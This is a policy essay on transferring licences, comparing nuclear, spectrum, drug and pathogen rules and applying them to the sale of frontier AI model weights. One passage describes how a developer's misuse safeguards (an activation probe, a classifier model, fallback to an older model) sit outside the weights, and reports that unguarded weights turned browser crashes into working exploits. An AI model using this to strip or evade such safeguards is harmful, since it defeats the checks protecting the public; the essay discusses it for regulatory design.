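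The commissioners turned down Pilgrim Watch's request on 12 November 2020, more than 21 months after the notice and 14 months after the closing. Unwinding the sale would have been awkward by then. Holtec had planned to draw on the trust from 2019, and it could not have returned money already spent on contractors. Entergy had also intended to leave the reactor sealed and dismantle it in the 2070s, decades later than Holtec planned to.

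### What the settlement added

By January 2020, Massachusetts had sued twice over the approval. It dropped both lawsuits and its hearing request in return for a settlement with Holtec. The state announced the settlement on 17 June 2020 in *AG Healey, Baker-Polito Administration Reach Agreement With Holtec Over Sale of Pilgrim* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2020).

The main addition was a minimum balance. Every year Holtec must estimate how much the trust will hold when the NRC releases most of the site for other uses. If the estimate is below $193.3 million, Holtec has 30 days to make up the difference. After the release, the trust must hold at least $38.4 million, a figure that the parties can adjust, until the used fuel has left the site. In its application, Holtec had projected a balance of about $217 million at the end of 2025, so the estimate could fall about $20 million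 below that before Holtec had to add money.

Under the agreement, Holtec must make up any shortfall in the trust first from damages it recovers from the US Department of Energy, and then from another source or with a guarantee. Holtec expected to recover hundreds of millions of dollars because the department had promised to collect Pilgrim's used fuel and failed to do so. The NRC's approval did not oblige Holtec to put any of that money into the trust. The agreement also requires Holtec to carry $30 million in pollution insurance, meet the state's clean-up standards and report to the state every month.

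These are duties under a contract with Massachusetts, not licence conditions. The NRC was not a party to the settlement and does not consider itself bound by it. The settlement also removed Massachusetts, the best-resourced objector, from the case. Pilgrim Watch had tried to adopt the state's arguments, but the commissioners held that a group must first have an admissible objection of its own and found that Pilgrim Watch had none.

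### How hard the NRC tests a buyer's finances

Critics of these reviews have long suspected that approval is nearly automatic. In 1998 Ohio Citizens for Responsible Energy described the new hearings as "a pro forma exercise". The NRC replied that the hearings gave objectors ample opportunity to build a record, and that it could still hold a formal hearing on a serious dispute of fact. No objector at Pilgrim got either the new type of hearing or a formal one.

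The financial test is also easier to pass than "reasonable assurance" suggests. The NRC accepts a funding plan if its assumptions are plausible, even when things could well turn out worse. It accepted Holtec's assumption that the Department of Energy would start removing the fuel in 2030 and finish by 2062. Pilgrim Watch calculated that another 57 years of storage would cost more than $380 million. The commissioners answered that a licence holder need not budget for such uncertain events.

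Holtec's margin was very thin for a plan of that length. A dollar left in the trust at the end of 2025 would have grown to about $2.12 after 38 years at 2 per cent (1.02^38). Ignoring tax, an overrun of only $1.7 million by the end of 2025 would therefore have used up the final $3.6 million. Holtec's estimates included a 17 per cent allowance for unexpected costs, or roughly $165 million, but Pilgrim Watch pointed out that Holtec expected to spend all of it. In November 2019, Holtec also presented a schedule that ran about two years longer.

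The NRC's main answer is that the review at transfer is only the first check. A licence holder must report every year on its spending, the balance of its decommissioning trust and the remaining costs. If the money falls short, the holder must add more or provide a guarantee. On this view, a projection made in 2018 need not be right about 2063, because the NRC can correct it each spring.

Two of the five commissioners thought this was not enough to deny a hearing on the finances. Jeff Baran wrote that the majority had played down the review at transfer, and that a hearing was the place to decide whether Holtec should have to pay some of its damages into the trust. Christopher Hanson agreed that parts of the financial objection deserved a hearing, adding that "future requirements cannot fulfill the obligations of an applicant now". Geoff Fettus of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental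 group, told Utility Dive that the federal rules on decommissioning were "far too weak".

The dissenters have the stronger case on this point. Yearly reports will reveal a shortfall, but somebody then has to pay, and the two Holtec companies had shown the NRC no money apart from the trust. The majority declined to assume that Holtec would break the rules by refusing to add more, but a company that has run out of money can't pay even if it is willing to. A regulator is better placed to ask for a parent company's guarantee before the sale, while the buyer still needs its approval. Massachusetts got its minimum balance in exchange for dropping a petition and two lawsuits.

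None of this proves that Pilgrim's money will run out. The latest official action against the new owner concerns its work on the site. *AG's Office Secures $125,000 Settlement With Holtec For Improper Asbestos Abatement* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a state court approved a consent judgment over asbestos removal and air pollution.

### Applying the rule to weights

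The wording of section 184 would suit a frontier licence well. If a similar rule applied to developer A, the imagined company with five licence conditions, it would cover B's purchase of A's shares or of A's parent, a merger in either direction, and a lender's seizure of the licensed business. It would probably also cover an exclusive software licence, because B would be taking over A's right to run the model. It is less clear that it would cover a sale of the weights alone, because section 184 restricts transfers of the licence, and A could argue that it had sold a file and kept its licence. This gap hardly matters for reactors, because the buyer of a plant cannot use it without a licence. A rule for frontier models would have to restrict transfers of the model as well as the licence, unless merely holding the weights required a licence.

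B would also have to show what a first-time applicant must show, which would close the gap in New York's law for a bank that has never trained a model. The deleted $50 million condition shows why the regulator should be careful with the matching amendment. If B asks to drop A's misuse filter because B has a different one, the regulator should treat that as a change to the model's safety and examine it before the sale.

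The NRC applies the same consent rule to licences for uranium and thorium, which travel by lorry, under the eCFR's *Inalienability of licenses*. A newer regulation, the eCFR's *Rights related to special nuclear material*, extends the rule to rights to use or produce the materials that can sustain a chain reaction. The comparison with AI models is therefore weakened less than it might seem by the fact that weights can be moved and a reactor can't. A bigger problem is that a seller can keep a copy of the weights, which is impossible with uranium.

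The NRC can concentrate on finances because a reactor's operators, procedures and safety equipment usually stay in place when the owner changes. The same is true of a share sale of A. In an asset sale, A's staff and safeguards may not come with the weights, so the review would have to be mainly technical. Leonardi's plan for keeping critical staff would make more sense in that case than it did for most reactors.

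A frontier regulator should not copy the NRC's provisional approval. The NRC could let Holtec close the sale while objections were pending because it could, at least in principle, order the plant back to Entergy. An order to return A's weights after 14 months would achieve little, because B could keep a copy. The decision would therefore have to be final before B received the weights, and if that took two years, the model might no longer be worth buying. Delay mattered much less to the companies at Pilgrim, because they had their sale within ten months of applying and only the objectors waited two years.

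## How does a spectrum licence change hands, and what counts as control?

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses companies to transmit on radio frequencies in the United States. Like the NRC, it checks the buyer's qualifications and must consent before a licence is transferred. But it must also find that the deal itself is good for the public, which gives it much more say over the terms. It used that power in 2026, when the satellite and mobile phone company EchoStar sought consent to sell $42.6 billion of licences to AT&T and SpaceX.

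### What section 310(d) requires

Under section 310(d) of the Communications Act of 1934, nobody may transfer a licence "or any rights thereunder" without first applying to the FCC. The FCC can approve a transfer only if it finds that the transfer will serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The section covers transfers made "voluntarily or involuntarily, directly or indirectly", and Congress used the same phrases for reactor licences twenty years later.

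The FCC must treat the buyer as if it were applying for the licence itself. But it may not consider whether the public would be better off if someone else got the licence, according to LegalFix's *§ 310. License ownership restrictions*. Suppose developer A agreed to sell its radio licence to company B, although a more capable company had offered slightly less. The FCC could reject B if the sale would harm the public, but not because the other company would be better, so the seller keeps the right to choose its buyer.

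The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) of 12 May, which approved the SpaceX sale, explains how the review works. The FCC first checks that the deal breaks no law and that the buyer has the necessary "citizenship, character, financial, technical, and other qualifications". It then looks for harms to the public, especially to competition, and for benefits. The companies must show that the benefits are more likely than not to occur. The FCC can attach conditions to prevent a harm or secure a promised benefit. If it still can't find that the deal serves the public, or if an important factual dispute remains, it must order a hearing.

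### Assignments, transfers of control and reorganisations

The FCC calls the passing of a licence to a different company, as in EchoStar's sales, an assignment. Both an assignment and a transfer of control, such as the sale of all the holder's shares, need consent in advance. For satellite licences, the FCC's *§ 25.119 Assignment or transfer of control of station authorization* (2018) applies this rule to control of a corporation "or any other entity", so holding the licence through a partnership doesn't avoid the need for consent.

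A company may also move a licence between two of its own subsidiaries. This still needs the FCC's consent, which can come quickly. The FCC must normally wait at least 30 days after announcing that it has accepted an application. Under section 309(c), in the official text on GovInfo, the wait doesn't apply if there is no "substantial change in ownership or control", or if the transfer is involuntary, such as one that follows the holder's death or bankruptcy.

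SpaceX and EchoStar relied on a similar idea in their deal, under which EchoStar's licences would go first to a trust run by a Bank of New York Mellon subsidiary, with SpaceX as the only beneficiary, and then to SpaceX. The companies described the transfer out of the trust as "practically speaking, pro forma" (a formality), and the FCC approved both steps together. It also waived its usual 180-day limit on closing a deal, so SpaceX can wait until 30 November 2027 to take the licences.

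That is more than 18 months after the approval. The delay does little harm with radio frequencies, which will be the same in 2027. But if a regulator approved the sale of A's model that far ahead, it would be judging safeguards and staff that B might no longer have when it received the weights.

### Who is really in control

Share ownership doesn't always settle who controls a licence holder. A company that owns no shares in a radio station can still run it under a management contract. In its 1963 *Intermountain Microwave* decision, the FCC set out six questions for deciding who has control. The table applies them to an invented deal in which B buys 30 per cent of A, hosts A's model in its own data centres, pays for the computing and takes most of the revenue.

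| Question | Answer for developer A |
|---|---|
| Does the licence holder have unrestricted use of its facilities? | No, because the model runs on B's servers |
| Who controls daily operations? | B runs the servers and A runs the misuse filter |
| Who makes policy decisions and files applications with the regulator? | A |
| Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff? | A |
| Who pays the bills? | Mostly B |
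| Who receives the profits? | Mostly B |

No single answer settles who has control. A probably still controls the model, because it decides what the model may do and employs the people who carry out those decisions. If B could also veto A's releases or replace its safety staff, B would more likely be in control than A, even with only 30 per cent of the shares.

These questions made it difficult to lease frequencies. A company that leases a frequency usually buys its own equipment, hires its own staff and keeps its own profits, so it would seem to have taken control without permission. The FCC's 2003 leasing rules therefore use a narrower test. If the licence holder still supervises and answers for the lessee's use of the frequencies, the parties need only notify the FCC. If the lessee takes over actual control and the main responsibility for following the rules, the FCC must approve the lease,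 although the licence stays in the original holder's name.

Before its purchase from EchoStar closed, AT&T was already using some of EchoStar's frequencies at nearly 23,000 sites under short-term leases, according to Converge Digest. The leases were easy to reverse because, if the sale had failed, AT&T would only have had to stop transmitting. A lease of A's weights would be much harder to undo.

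Leasing doesn't always let the holder pass on its duties. Under one FCC rule, a licence holder that leases frequencies to a satellite operator can't count the satellite service towards its own duty to build a network.

### Penalties for a transfer without consent

The FCC's starting fines for skipping consent have long been small, at $8,000 for an unauthorised transfer of real control and $1,000 for an internal reorganisation without approval. The FCC can impose larger fines for serious or repeated violations, and it can also revoke the licence.

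Revocation is the penalty large companies have reason to fear, because a phone network can't operate in secret and a company that loses its licence has to switch off its transmitters. A's weights would work just as well after a regulator revoked the licence, so a fine of a few thousand dollars would give B little reason to ask for approval first.

### Why EchoStar sold its licences

EchoStar's licences were already subject to conditions from an earlier deal. In 2019, when T-Mobile was merging with Sprint, Dish Network agreed to buy Sprint's Boost Mobile business and promised to build a new national 5G network. In 2020 the FCC made that promise a condition of Dish's licences. Dish later became part of EchoStar, and in 2024 the company got more time to build the network.

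Brendan Carr, who became the FCC's chairman in 2025, objected to that extension. SpaceX had complained that Dish "barely uses" the frequencies, and Carr threatened to revoke the licences, according to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026). EchoStar agreed in August 2025 to sell some of its licences to AT&T for $23 billion. In September it agreed to sell others to SpaceX for about $17 billion, and in November another $2.6 billion worth.

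Carr dropped two investigations of EchoStar soon after the SpaceX deal (Communications Daily, *EchoStar Expected to Get FCC OK to Pursue Spectrum Deals*, 2025). EchoStar says he had told it to sell or face revocation (Broadband Breakfast, *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale*, 2026).

The pressure seems to have been real, but EchoStar also had reason to sell because it was short of cash. In May and June 2025 it missed interest payments of about $326 million and $183 million, though it made both later in June. RCR Wireless' *EchoStar sell-off shows inefficiencies of exclusive spectrum* (2026) names both causes and concludes that the company "jumped before it was pushed". EchoStar has a reason to emphasise the FCC's role. Its subsidiary Dish Wireless has told thousands of contractors that it no longer has to perform its contracts, and that claim may be easier to defend if the government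 forced the sale.

### What happened to the duty to build

The old rules required the holder to cover 70 or 75 per cent of the population in each licence area, depending on the frequency. A holder that missed the final deadline would automatically lose its licence for that area. EchoStar's deadlines for the licences it was selling to SpaceX fell in June and October 2025. EchoStar told the FCC that it had finished building in some areas and asked for more time in others.

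The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, wanted the FCC to take back the licences and auction them. Section 310(d) prevented it from arguing that its members would use the frequencies better than SpaceX, but it could argue that EchoStar had failed to build. The FCC answered that the licences were still active and that its rules allow a company to sell such licences before building a network. It then gave SpaceX new deadlines and declared EchoStar's filings moot. The FCC therefore never decided whether EchoStar had met its obligations, and EchoStar could sell licences it might otherwise have lost.

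SpaceX plans to connect phones directly to satellites, so the FCC replaced the old duty with one about the quality of that service. By 30 November 2029, two years after the planned closing, customers outdoors must be able to get a signal of a set strength at least 70 per cent of the time across 90 per cent of each licence area. The figure rises to 80 per cent of the time in 2031 and 90 per cent in 2036, when the signal must also be stronger. If SpaceX misses both earlier deadlines, the final deadline moves from 2036 to 2033. If it misses the final deadline in any area, it loses the licence there and cannot get it back.

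AT&T got less freedom. According to an FCC summary, it received no extra time to build a network on the frequencies it had been leasing. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves EchoStar Spectrum Sales, With Escrow Requirement* (2026) reported that on another band AT&T must reach 40 per cent coverage in three years instead of five.

Private promises about a licence may not bind the buyer. In an earlier deal, Liberty Latin America bought EchoStar's licences to use certain frequencies on the ground in Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands, while EchoStar kept the right to use the same frequencies by satellite. Liberty argued that EchoStar had given up its protection against interference there, and that SpaceX should have to respect this. The FCC held instead that any such concession would bind only EchoStar and would not "run with the license". By contrast, the FCC's own rule that ground networks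 must protect satellite services does bind later holders. If A privately promised a customer never to remove the misuse filter, a regulator that followed this reasoning would hold B to the promise only if it was also a licence condition.

### The $2.4 billion fund

The most disputed condition concerned the companies that had built EchoStar's network. Dish Wireless had signed contracts with tower owners and construction firms, but other EchoStar subsidiaries held the licences. After EchoStar announced the sales, Dish Wireless stopped paying many of these companies and said it wouldn't receive any of the proceeds. The companies feared that even if they won their lawsuits, Dish Wireless would have no money to pay them.

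The FCC made EchoStar put $2.4 billion, about 6 per cent of the total sale price, into a fund to pay claims once the parties settled them or a court upheld them. The FCC reasoned that EchoStar had hired the builders to do work its licences required. Before the approval, EchoStar had warned that any conditions could scuttle the deals, according to Inside Towers' *FCC OKs EchoStar Spectrum Sale, With Conditions*. It told the FCC that such a fund would be illegal and unmanageable.

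EchoStar nevertheless closed the AT&T sale on 28 July 2026 and paid into the fund. Dish Wireless had filed for bankruptcy on 30 June, and according to the bankruptcy papers, a loan from another EchoStar subsidiary, on which $8.8 billion was still owed, might count as a claim on the fund. If the builders had proved claims of $3 billion and the fund had paid everyone in proportion to their claims, about $1.8 billion of the fund's $2.4 billion would have gone to that subsidiary.

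The FCC ruled out such claims in a second *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), dated 30 July. It could do so because, when it approved the sales, it had reserved the power to change the fund's procedures. EchoStar has objected to the ruling, as Neenan (2026) reported on 1 September in *EchoStar Says Subsidiaries Should be Able to Draw on FCC Trust*.

The network has not survived. *Tower Companies Own Thousands of Abandoned Dish Radios* (Neenan, 2026) reported in October that the bankruptcy court had let Dish Wireless abandon its equipment in July, leaving tower owners and landlords with thousands of its radios. The parties paused the case until 4 November to try mediation. On 5 November, *Tower Asks For Waiver, Clarification Related To Echostar Fund* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that a tower landlord had asked the FCC to clarify or waive the fund's rules.

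SpaceX has since discussed buying Boost Mobile, according to Mediasat's *SpaceX може купити Boost Mobile, щоб вийти на ринок мобільного зв’язку США* (2026), which cites the Washington Post. Boost depends on contracts to use AT&T's and T-Mobile's networks, and SpaceX may need both companies' agreement to take over those contracts. Even if a regulator approves a sale, the buyer may lack the private contracts it needs to run the business.

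### Can the FCC demand too much?

Critics of the public-interest test argue that a company waiting for approval will promise almost anything, including things that have little to do with the deal. In May 2025, for example, the FCC approved Verizon's purchase of the broadband company Frontier after Verizon promised to end its diversity programmes. EchoStar made a related complaint about the fund, calling it an "unprecedented involuntary escrow condition" in a statement to Fierce Network (*FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar’s spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX*).

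The FCC replies that it imposes conditions only for problems connected to the transaction. In the SpaceX case, it turned down the Rural Wireless Association's requests about roaming and satellite access because they raised industry-wide issues. It also refused to guarantee other satellite companies access to SpaceX's frequencies. It defended the fund as a response to harms "specific to this transaction".

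The fund does have a connection to the licences, since Dish's promise to build the network was one of their conditions. EchoStar's stronger argument is that it could not have predicted the demand. The FCC itself called the facts "precedentially novel", and EchoStar learned of the $2.4 billion demand on the day of approval. EchoStar could have refused and kept the licences, but the FCC's chairman had already threatened to revoke them. A company facing that threat can't easily refuse a condition, even one with a weak legal basis.

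Promises made to win approval can also fail. Dish's network was supposed to give the United States a fourth national carrier after T-Mobile absorbed Sprint. At the Justice Department's request, a federal judge ended EchoStar's obligation to operate a mobile network on 17 July 2026.

### The public interest and safety

The FCC devoted little of its SpaceX order to whether the company was fit to hold the licences. It noted that it had approved SpaceX before, and it rejected a claim of Chinese influence as unsupported. Most of the order deals with competition and how well SpaceX would use the frequencies. The FCC looks more closely at a buyer that would hold about a third of the suitable spectrum in a local market. That threshold is currently 385 megahertz, and SpaceX would hold at most 75.

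A test of fitness and safety, like the NRC's, leaves most of this out. If B already owned three of the five most capable models and wanted A's, it might easily pass a safety review because it would have experienced staff and secure servers. Only a public-interest test would let the regulator object that one company was gaining too much power. But that test also lets a regulator weigh harms against benefits, so the regulator could accept weaker safeguards in return for cheaper or more widely available AI. The FCC requires a buyer to be qualified whatever benefits the deal promises, and an AI regulator with a public-interest test would need to treat safety the same way.

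## Should licence conditions follow the weights, the holder or both?

Some licence conditions should probably follow the weights and others the holder. Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can guard or delete it, so those duties can follow the weights to every holder. Running a misuse filter or a new round of tests takes software and staff that don't come with the weights, so a regulator needs to examine the holder before relying on it to do either. Existing laws deal with the sale of a licensed thing in four main ways, and most of them assume the seller no longer has what it sold.

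### Four rules for a sale

Under a lapse rule, the licence ends when the model, or control of the company that holds it, passes to someone else, and the buyer then applies for a new one. Under a possession rule, the conditions bind whoever has the weights, and the regulator doesn't have to decide anything. Under a consent rule, like the NRC's for reactors and the FCC's for radio frequencies, the licence passes once the regulator approves the buyer. Under a notice rule, it passes when the parties tell the regulator, provided the buyer adopts the seller's commitments.

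The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a notice rule for medicines. A company applies to the FDA to sell a medicine and may later sell the application to another company. The transfer procedure in 21 CFR 314.72, reproduced in FindLaw's *Change in ownership of an application*, consists of paperwork. The old owner sends the FDA a letter stating that all rights have passed to the new owner. The new owner sends a signed form, the date of the change and its commitment to the "agreements, promises, and conditions" the old owner made in the application. The new owner must also have a complete copy of the approved application and its records, or ask the FDA for one.

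The FDA's rules for changing the ownership of an application have no approval step. For generic drugs, FDA staff check that both owners have sent the right documents, according to GaBI Online's *FDA’s new MAPP explains route for changing ownership of generic drug applications*. Under the rule for new tobacco products, in CustomsMobile's *Change in ownership of an application*, both owners sign a notice that the old owner's "rights and responsibilities" have passed to the new one.

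Notice probably works for medicines because so much of what makes a pill safe is set out in the application. If the same factory keeps making the same pill, a new owner changes little, and the owner must tell the FDA if it changes the approved conditions. Company B could just as easily promise to run developer A's misuse filter, even if it employed nobody who knew how. The FDA's requirement for a complete file is still worth copying, because B would need A's old test results to judge whether a modification had made the model more dangerous. A regulator with its own copy could supply them even if A had closed.

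The US rules on dangerous pathogens are much stricter. They cover "select agents and toxins", a government list that includes the smallpox virus. Under 42 CFR 73.16, as reproduced by FindLaw, a laboratory generally needs approval from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture's inspection service for each transfer to another organisation. The recipient must already be registered for that agent. The approval lasts 30 days, but becomes void immediately if any fact supporting it changes. The recipient must report the delivery within two business days, and must also report a package that is more than 48 hours late.

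The eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* limits a laboratory's registration to one physical location, specific agents and specific activities, for three years at most. The government vets the organisation and the people who own or control it, with exemptions for public bodies. A change of ownership or control needs prior approval, and the buyer of even a single vial must go through the government before receiving it.

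Pathogens resemble model weights more closely than uranium does, because a laboratory can send away a sample and grow more from what it kept. The pathogen rules account for this by keeping the laboratory registered after it sends a sample. The laboratory can ask to end its registration only when it no longer possesses or uses any listed agents.

### Who would have to meet A's five conditions

Developer A's licence requires secured servers in member states, a misuse filter, incident reports within 72 hours, new tests after any modification, and the weights to be placed in custody or deleted when A stops operating the model. The table applies each rule to a purchase by B. It assumes that the lapse and consent rules cover changes of control, and that no other law forbids holding the weights without a licence.

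| Rule | Share sale | Asset sale, A keeps no copy | Asset sale, A keeps a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Nobody has any duties until A gets a new licence under B's ownership | Nobody has any duties until B gets its own licence | B has duties once it gets a licence; A has none |
| Possession | A must meet all five; B has no direct duties | B must meet all five from delivery | A and B must each meet all five for their own copy |
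| Consent | A must meet all five; the regulator can demand promises from B before approving | B must meet all five, with any changes the regulator makes | B must meet all five; A must do only what the approval requires of it |
| Notice | A must meet all five, and nobody gives notice because the licence holder is the same | B must meet all five because it promised to | B must meet all five; A has no duties after signing over its rights |

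The lapse rule could leave the weights unguarded, even though it sounds like the strictest of the four. A's duty to use secured servers is a condition of its licence, so it would end when the licence lapsed. If the regulator took eight months to decide on the new application, A or B could keep the model on an ordinary office server throughout. A legislature could prevent this by keeping the old conditions in force until the regulator decides, or by making the buyer get its licence before the sale closes. The second fix would make the lapse rule much like a consent rule, with the useful difference that the regulator would write new conditions and could bring an old model up to current standards.

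When B buys A's shares, only the consent rule gives the regulator a natural chance to impose conditions on B itself. Under the possession and notice rules, B could cut A's security budget and leave A to pay any resulting fine.

### Safeguards outside the file

Most of A's conditions concern the AI system, but an asset sale may include only the model, so a buyer can have a duty to run a filter without having one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU's AI Act treats a model, which is at its core a set of weights, as one component of an AI system. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, a draft federal statute (Ball, 2025), defines a system as one or more models together with code, configuration, tools, interfaces and the infrastructure that runs them.

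Anthropic's latest releases show that much of a product's safety can depend on safeguards outside the weights. In September 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5.1 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, to vetted organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights", so someone who had only the weights could not tell which product they came from.

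Fable's cybersecurity filter has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that looks related to hacking. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request. Anthropic therefore judges that Fable is no more useful for cyberattacks than Opus 4.8.

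The same weights are far more dangerous with those safeguards off. In one test, Anthropic gave the model known crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked it to turn them into working attacks on the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of Firefox's usual defences absent. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts.

A company that bought only Fable's weights would therefore be buying the model behind Mythos. To offer Fable as Anthropic does, it would also need the probe, the classifier model and Opus 4.8. It would need Claude Opus 5 too, which, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, handled the biology requests that Fable's filters caught during testing. Even then, the probe might stop working properly if the buyer trained the model further, because the probe reads activity inside the model.

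The refusals that a model learns in training transfer with its weights. But Anthropic found that its model handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions before the user's question. Those instructions are stored on Anthropic's servers, separately from the weights. Anthropic also decides who may use Mythos, in one programme jointly with the US government, and a buyer would need to persuade the government to continue that programme.

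B could build its own safeguards. Anthropic trained its cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges and then on attacks that its automated testers generated, and another competent company could do something similar. But the work would take time, and B would have the weights from the first day.

### The case for licensing the holder

Most of A's conditions require continuing work, which is the main reason to license the company that does it. Smith points out that even leading developers discover new capabilities and safety problems after training and releasing a model. A test that A passed last year can't show whether B would notice such a problem and know how to respond. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* also treats the operator as important, and its process includes a step that transfers ownership of a model to a national body or an international consortium "for safe operation".

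Licensing the holder need not require a long government inquiry into every sale. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) proposes AI permits based on independent private audits. An auditor could examine the buyer's staff and servers while the buyer was still negotiating the price.

A licence for competent companies regulates only the companies that have one. A thief or a careless cloud company could have the same weights and have no duties to the regulator, and so could A if it sold the model but kept a copy. The obvious remedy is to forbid anyone to hold the weights without a licence, which is itself a rule about the weights. A holder licence therefore needs at least one possession rule to work.

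### The case for conditions on the weights

A possession rule would apply to whoever holds the weights. A company would have the same duties whether it bought the weights, received them in a merger or borrowed them from an affiliate, so the regulator would not have to foresee every kind of deal. The company would have these duties even if it had never trained a model, whereas New York's current definitions depend on whether it has.

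An early version of California's SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied one duty to possession of copies. According to LegiPlex, a developer would have had to report safety incidents affecting its model, including derivative versions within its "custody, control, or possession". A seller that kept such a version would still have had to report incidents affecting it. However, the duty fell on the developer, so a buyer that had developed nothing could have escaped it.

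The best objection to a possession rule is that it binds people who can't comply. A bank that took A's weights as security for a loan would be in breach as soon as it started running the model without a filter, and the regulator could only punish it afterwards. A cloud company might not know that a customer's encrypted backup contained a frontier model.

It is also hard to say when a modified model stops being the same model. Under Ball's draft, a company that fine-tunes or substantially modifies a model's weights becomes the developer of the new version. That makes the company responsible for the new version, but it doesn't settle whether the old licence conditions still apply. A regulator could apply them to any version built from the licensed weights. Without such a rule, B could escape the conditions with a little fine-tuning.

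The objection that some holders can't comply is much weaker if the law divides A's conditions. Secured storage and eventual deletion could bind every holder, since even a bank can store a file securely or pay somebody to do it. The filter and the re-testing could apply only to a company licensed to run or modify the model, and nobody else would be allowed to do either. Every holder would have to report theft, and operators would also have to report misuse by customers, which other holders are unlikely to see.

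An unlicensed holder would also need a lawful way to get rid of a copy. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2021) allows an unregistered holder of a pathogen to transfer it to a registered one, with approval. A bank with an unwanted copy of A's weights could similarly hand it to a licensed company or an approved custodian without first qualifying to run the model.

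### When the seller keeps a copy

A may have good reasons to keep a copy of the model it sold, such as defending itself in a lawsuit or comparing a new model with the old one. The regulator could allow this if A stayed licensed for that copy and kept meeting the storage conditions. A copy that A forgets about or hides would be harder to regulate.

If somebody then misuses the model, it may be impossible to tell which copy they used, since both produce the same kinds of answers. Ball's draft would have courts consider who had "material control", meaning both the technical ability and the legal authority to direct the system in the context that caused the harm. That test is sensible when everyone knows which system caused the harm, but with two identical copies, an injured person might be unable to show whether A or B was in control.

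Joint liability would avoid this problem. A and B would each be liable for the full harm from either copy, and whichever paid damages could try to recover a share from the other. This would give A a strong reason to delete its copy, and B a reason to insist on the deletion before paying for the model.

A could fairly object that it might have to pay for B's carelessness years after the sale. A's liability could therefore exclude any harm that clearly came from B's service, and end once the regulator accepted A's evidence of deletion. Watermarks might help to show whose service produced a text. To comply with EU rules, Anthropic now adds an invisible statistical pattern to text from its newest models, which a detection tool can look for. If A and B used different patterns, an investigator could sometimes tell their text apart, though anyone running a secret copy would presumably leave the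 watermark off.

A register of copies would help the regulator before anything went wrong. The pathogen rules in the eCFR offer a fairly detailed model. A laboratory must record the source of each agent in long-term storage, where the agent is kept, who moves it and what finally happens to it. The laboratory must also carry out a full audit if it relocates a collection, if a scientist in charge of the agents arrives or leaves, or if something goes missing. The government can inspect without warning.

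A's register would need to list versions as well as locations. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points in training and has a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which may be the most dangerous version. Anthropic also offers Fable through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so the register would have to record which of them, if any, had a copy.

A regulator could identify each file on the register by a fingerprint, a short number calculated from the file's contents. Exact copies have the same fingerprint, but changing a single weight changes it, so an inspector who searched A's servers for the fingerprint would miss a compressed or slightly altered version. A register is a good way to keep an honest company from losing track of its copies, but it is much less useful against a dishonest one, since A's 2 terabytes would fit on a portable drive.

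### Deletion certificates and proof

When A says it has deleted its copies, the regulator could ask for a certificate. Laboratories already sign similar certificates for pathogens they have made harmless. Under the US federal regulations in the eCFR, the certificate gives the date, the method and the name of the scientist in charge. The laboratory must also keep data showing that the method works and a description of how it tests for surviving organisms.

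A deletion certificate for A could list how and when A erased each item on the register. It would be more credible if a senior executive signed it and could go to prison for lying. The early version of SB 1047 had a similar requirement for compliance, though not for deletion. According to LegiPlex, a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

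An inspector can check part of such a certificate. If A says it has erased a drive, the inspector can fill the whole drive with random data and read it all back, which leaves practically no room for the old weights. This is good evidence about that drive, but the inspector still can't tell whether another drive holds a copy.

Much of the research on proving erasure deals with machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training data from a model that stays in use. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* describes one approach.

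At each training step, the developer records the weights, the data used and the rule for updating the weights. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a version in which a checker can repeat the steps, allowing for a small error, and confirm that the unwanted data was not used.

Other researchers use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how such a proof could show that a developer had removed someone's data while keeping the weights secret. But the person also has to check every later update, in case the developer puts the data back. The proofs are also large and slow for big models, as *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) notes.

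All of these methods need a model that the checker can examine or ask questions about. They can't establish that A has no other copy of the weights, because A can present exactly the same evidence whether it has deleted every copy or kept one on a hidden drive.

Encryption offers a more promising route. In cryptographic erasure, a company stores data only in encrypted form and later destroys the key, which makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) applies the idea to the stored memories of AI agents. It also cites 2026 work that found that entries marked as deleted in one type of database could still be reconstructed, so it matters what a company means by "deleted".

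Even if a model's weights are encrypted, a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and someone could copy them then. A secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into, could prevent this. But most enclaves have too little memory for large models, according to *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning*.

The regulator would have to act well before a sale to be able to verify that the seller had deleted its copies of the weights. If the seller had kept the weights encrypted since training and logged every use of the key, destroying the key would be fairly convincing evidence of deletion. If the weights had spent a year unencrypted on ordinary servers, no test at the time of the sale could show where all the copies had gone.

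### Why a contract is not enough

A could write all five conditions into its contract with B. But a contract generally binds only the parties to it. If B resold the weights to company C, C would owe A nothing unless C had made its own promise. A could require B to get the same promise from every later buyer. If B failed, A could sue B, but C would still have the model and would have no duty to run a filter.

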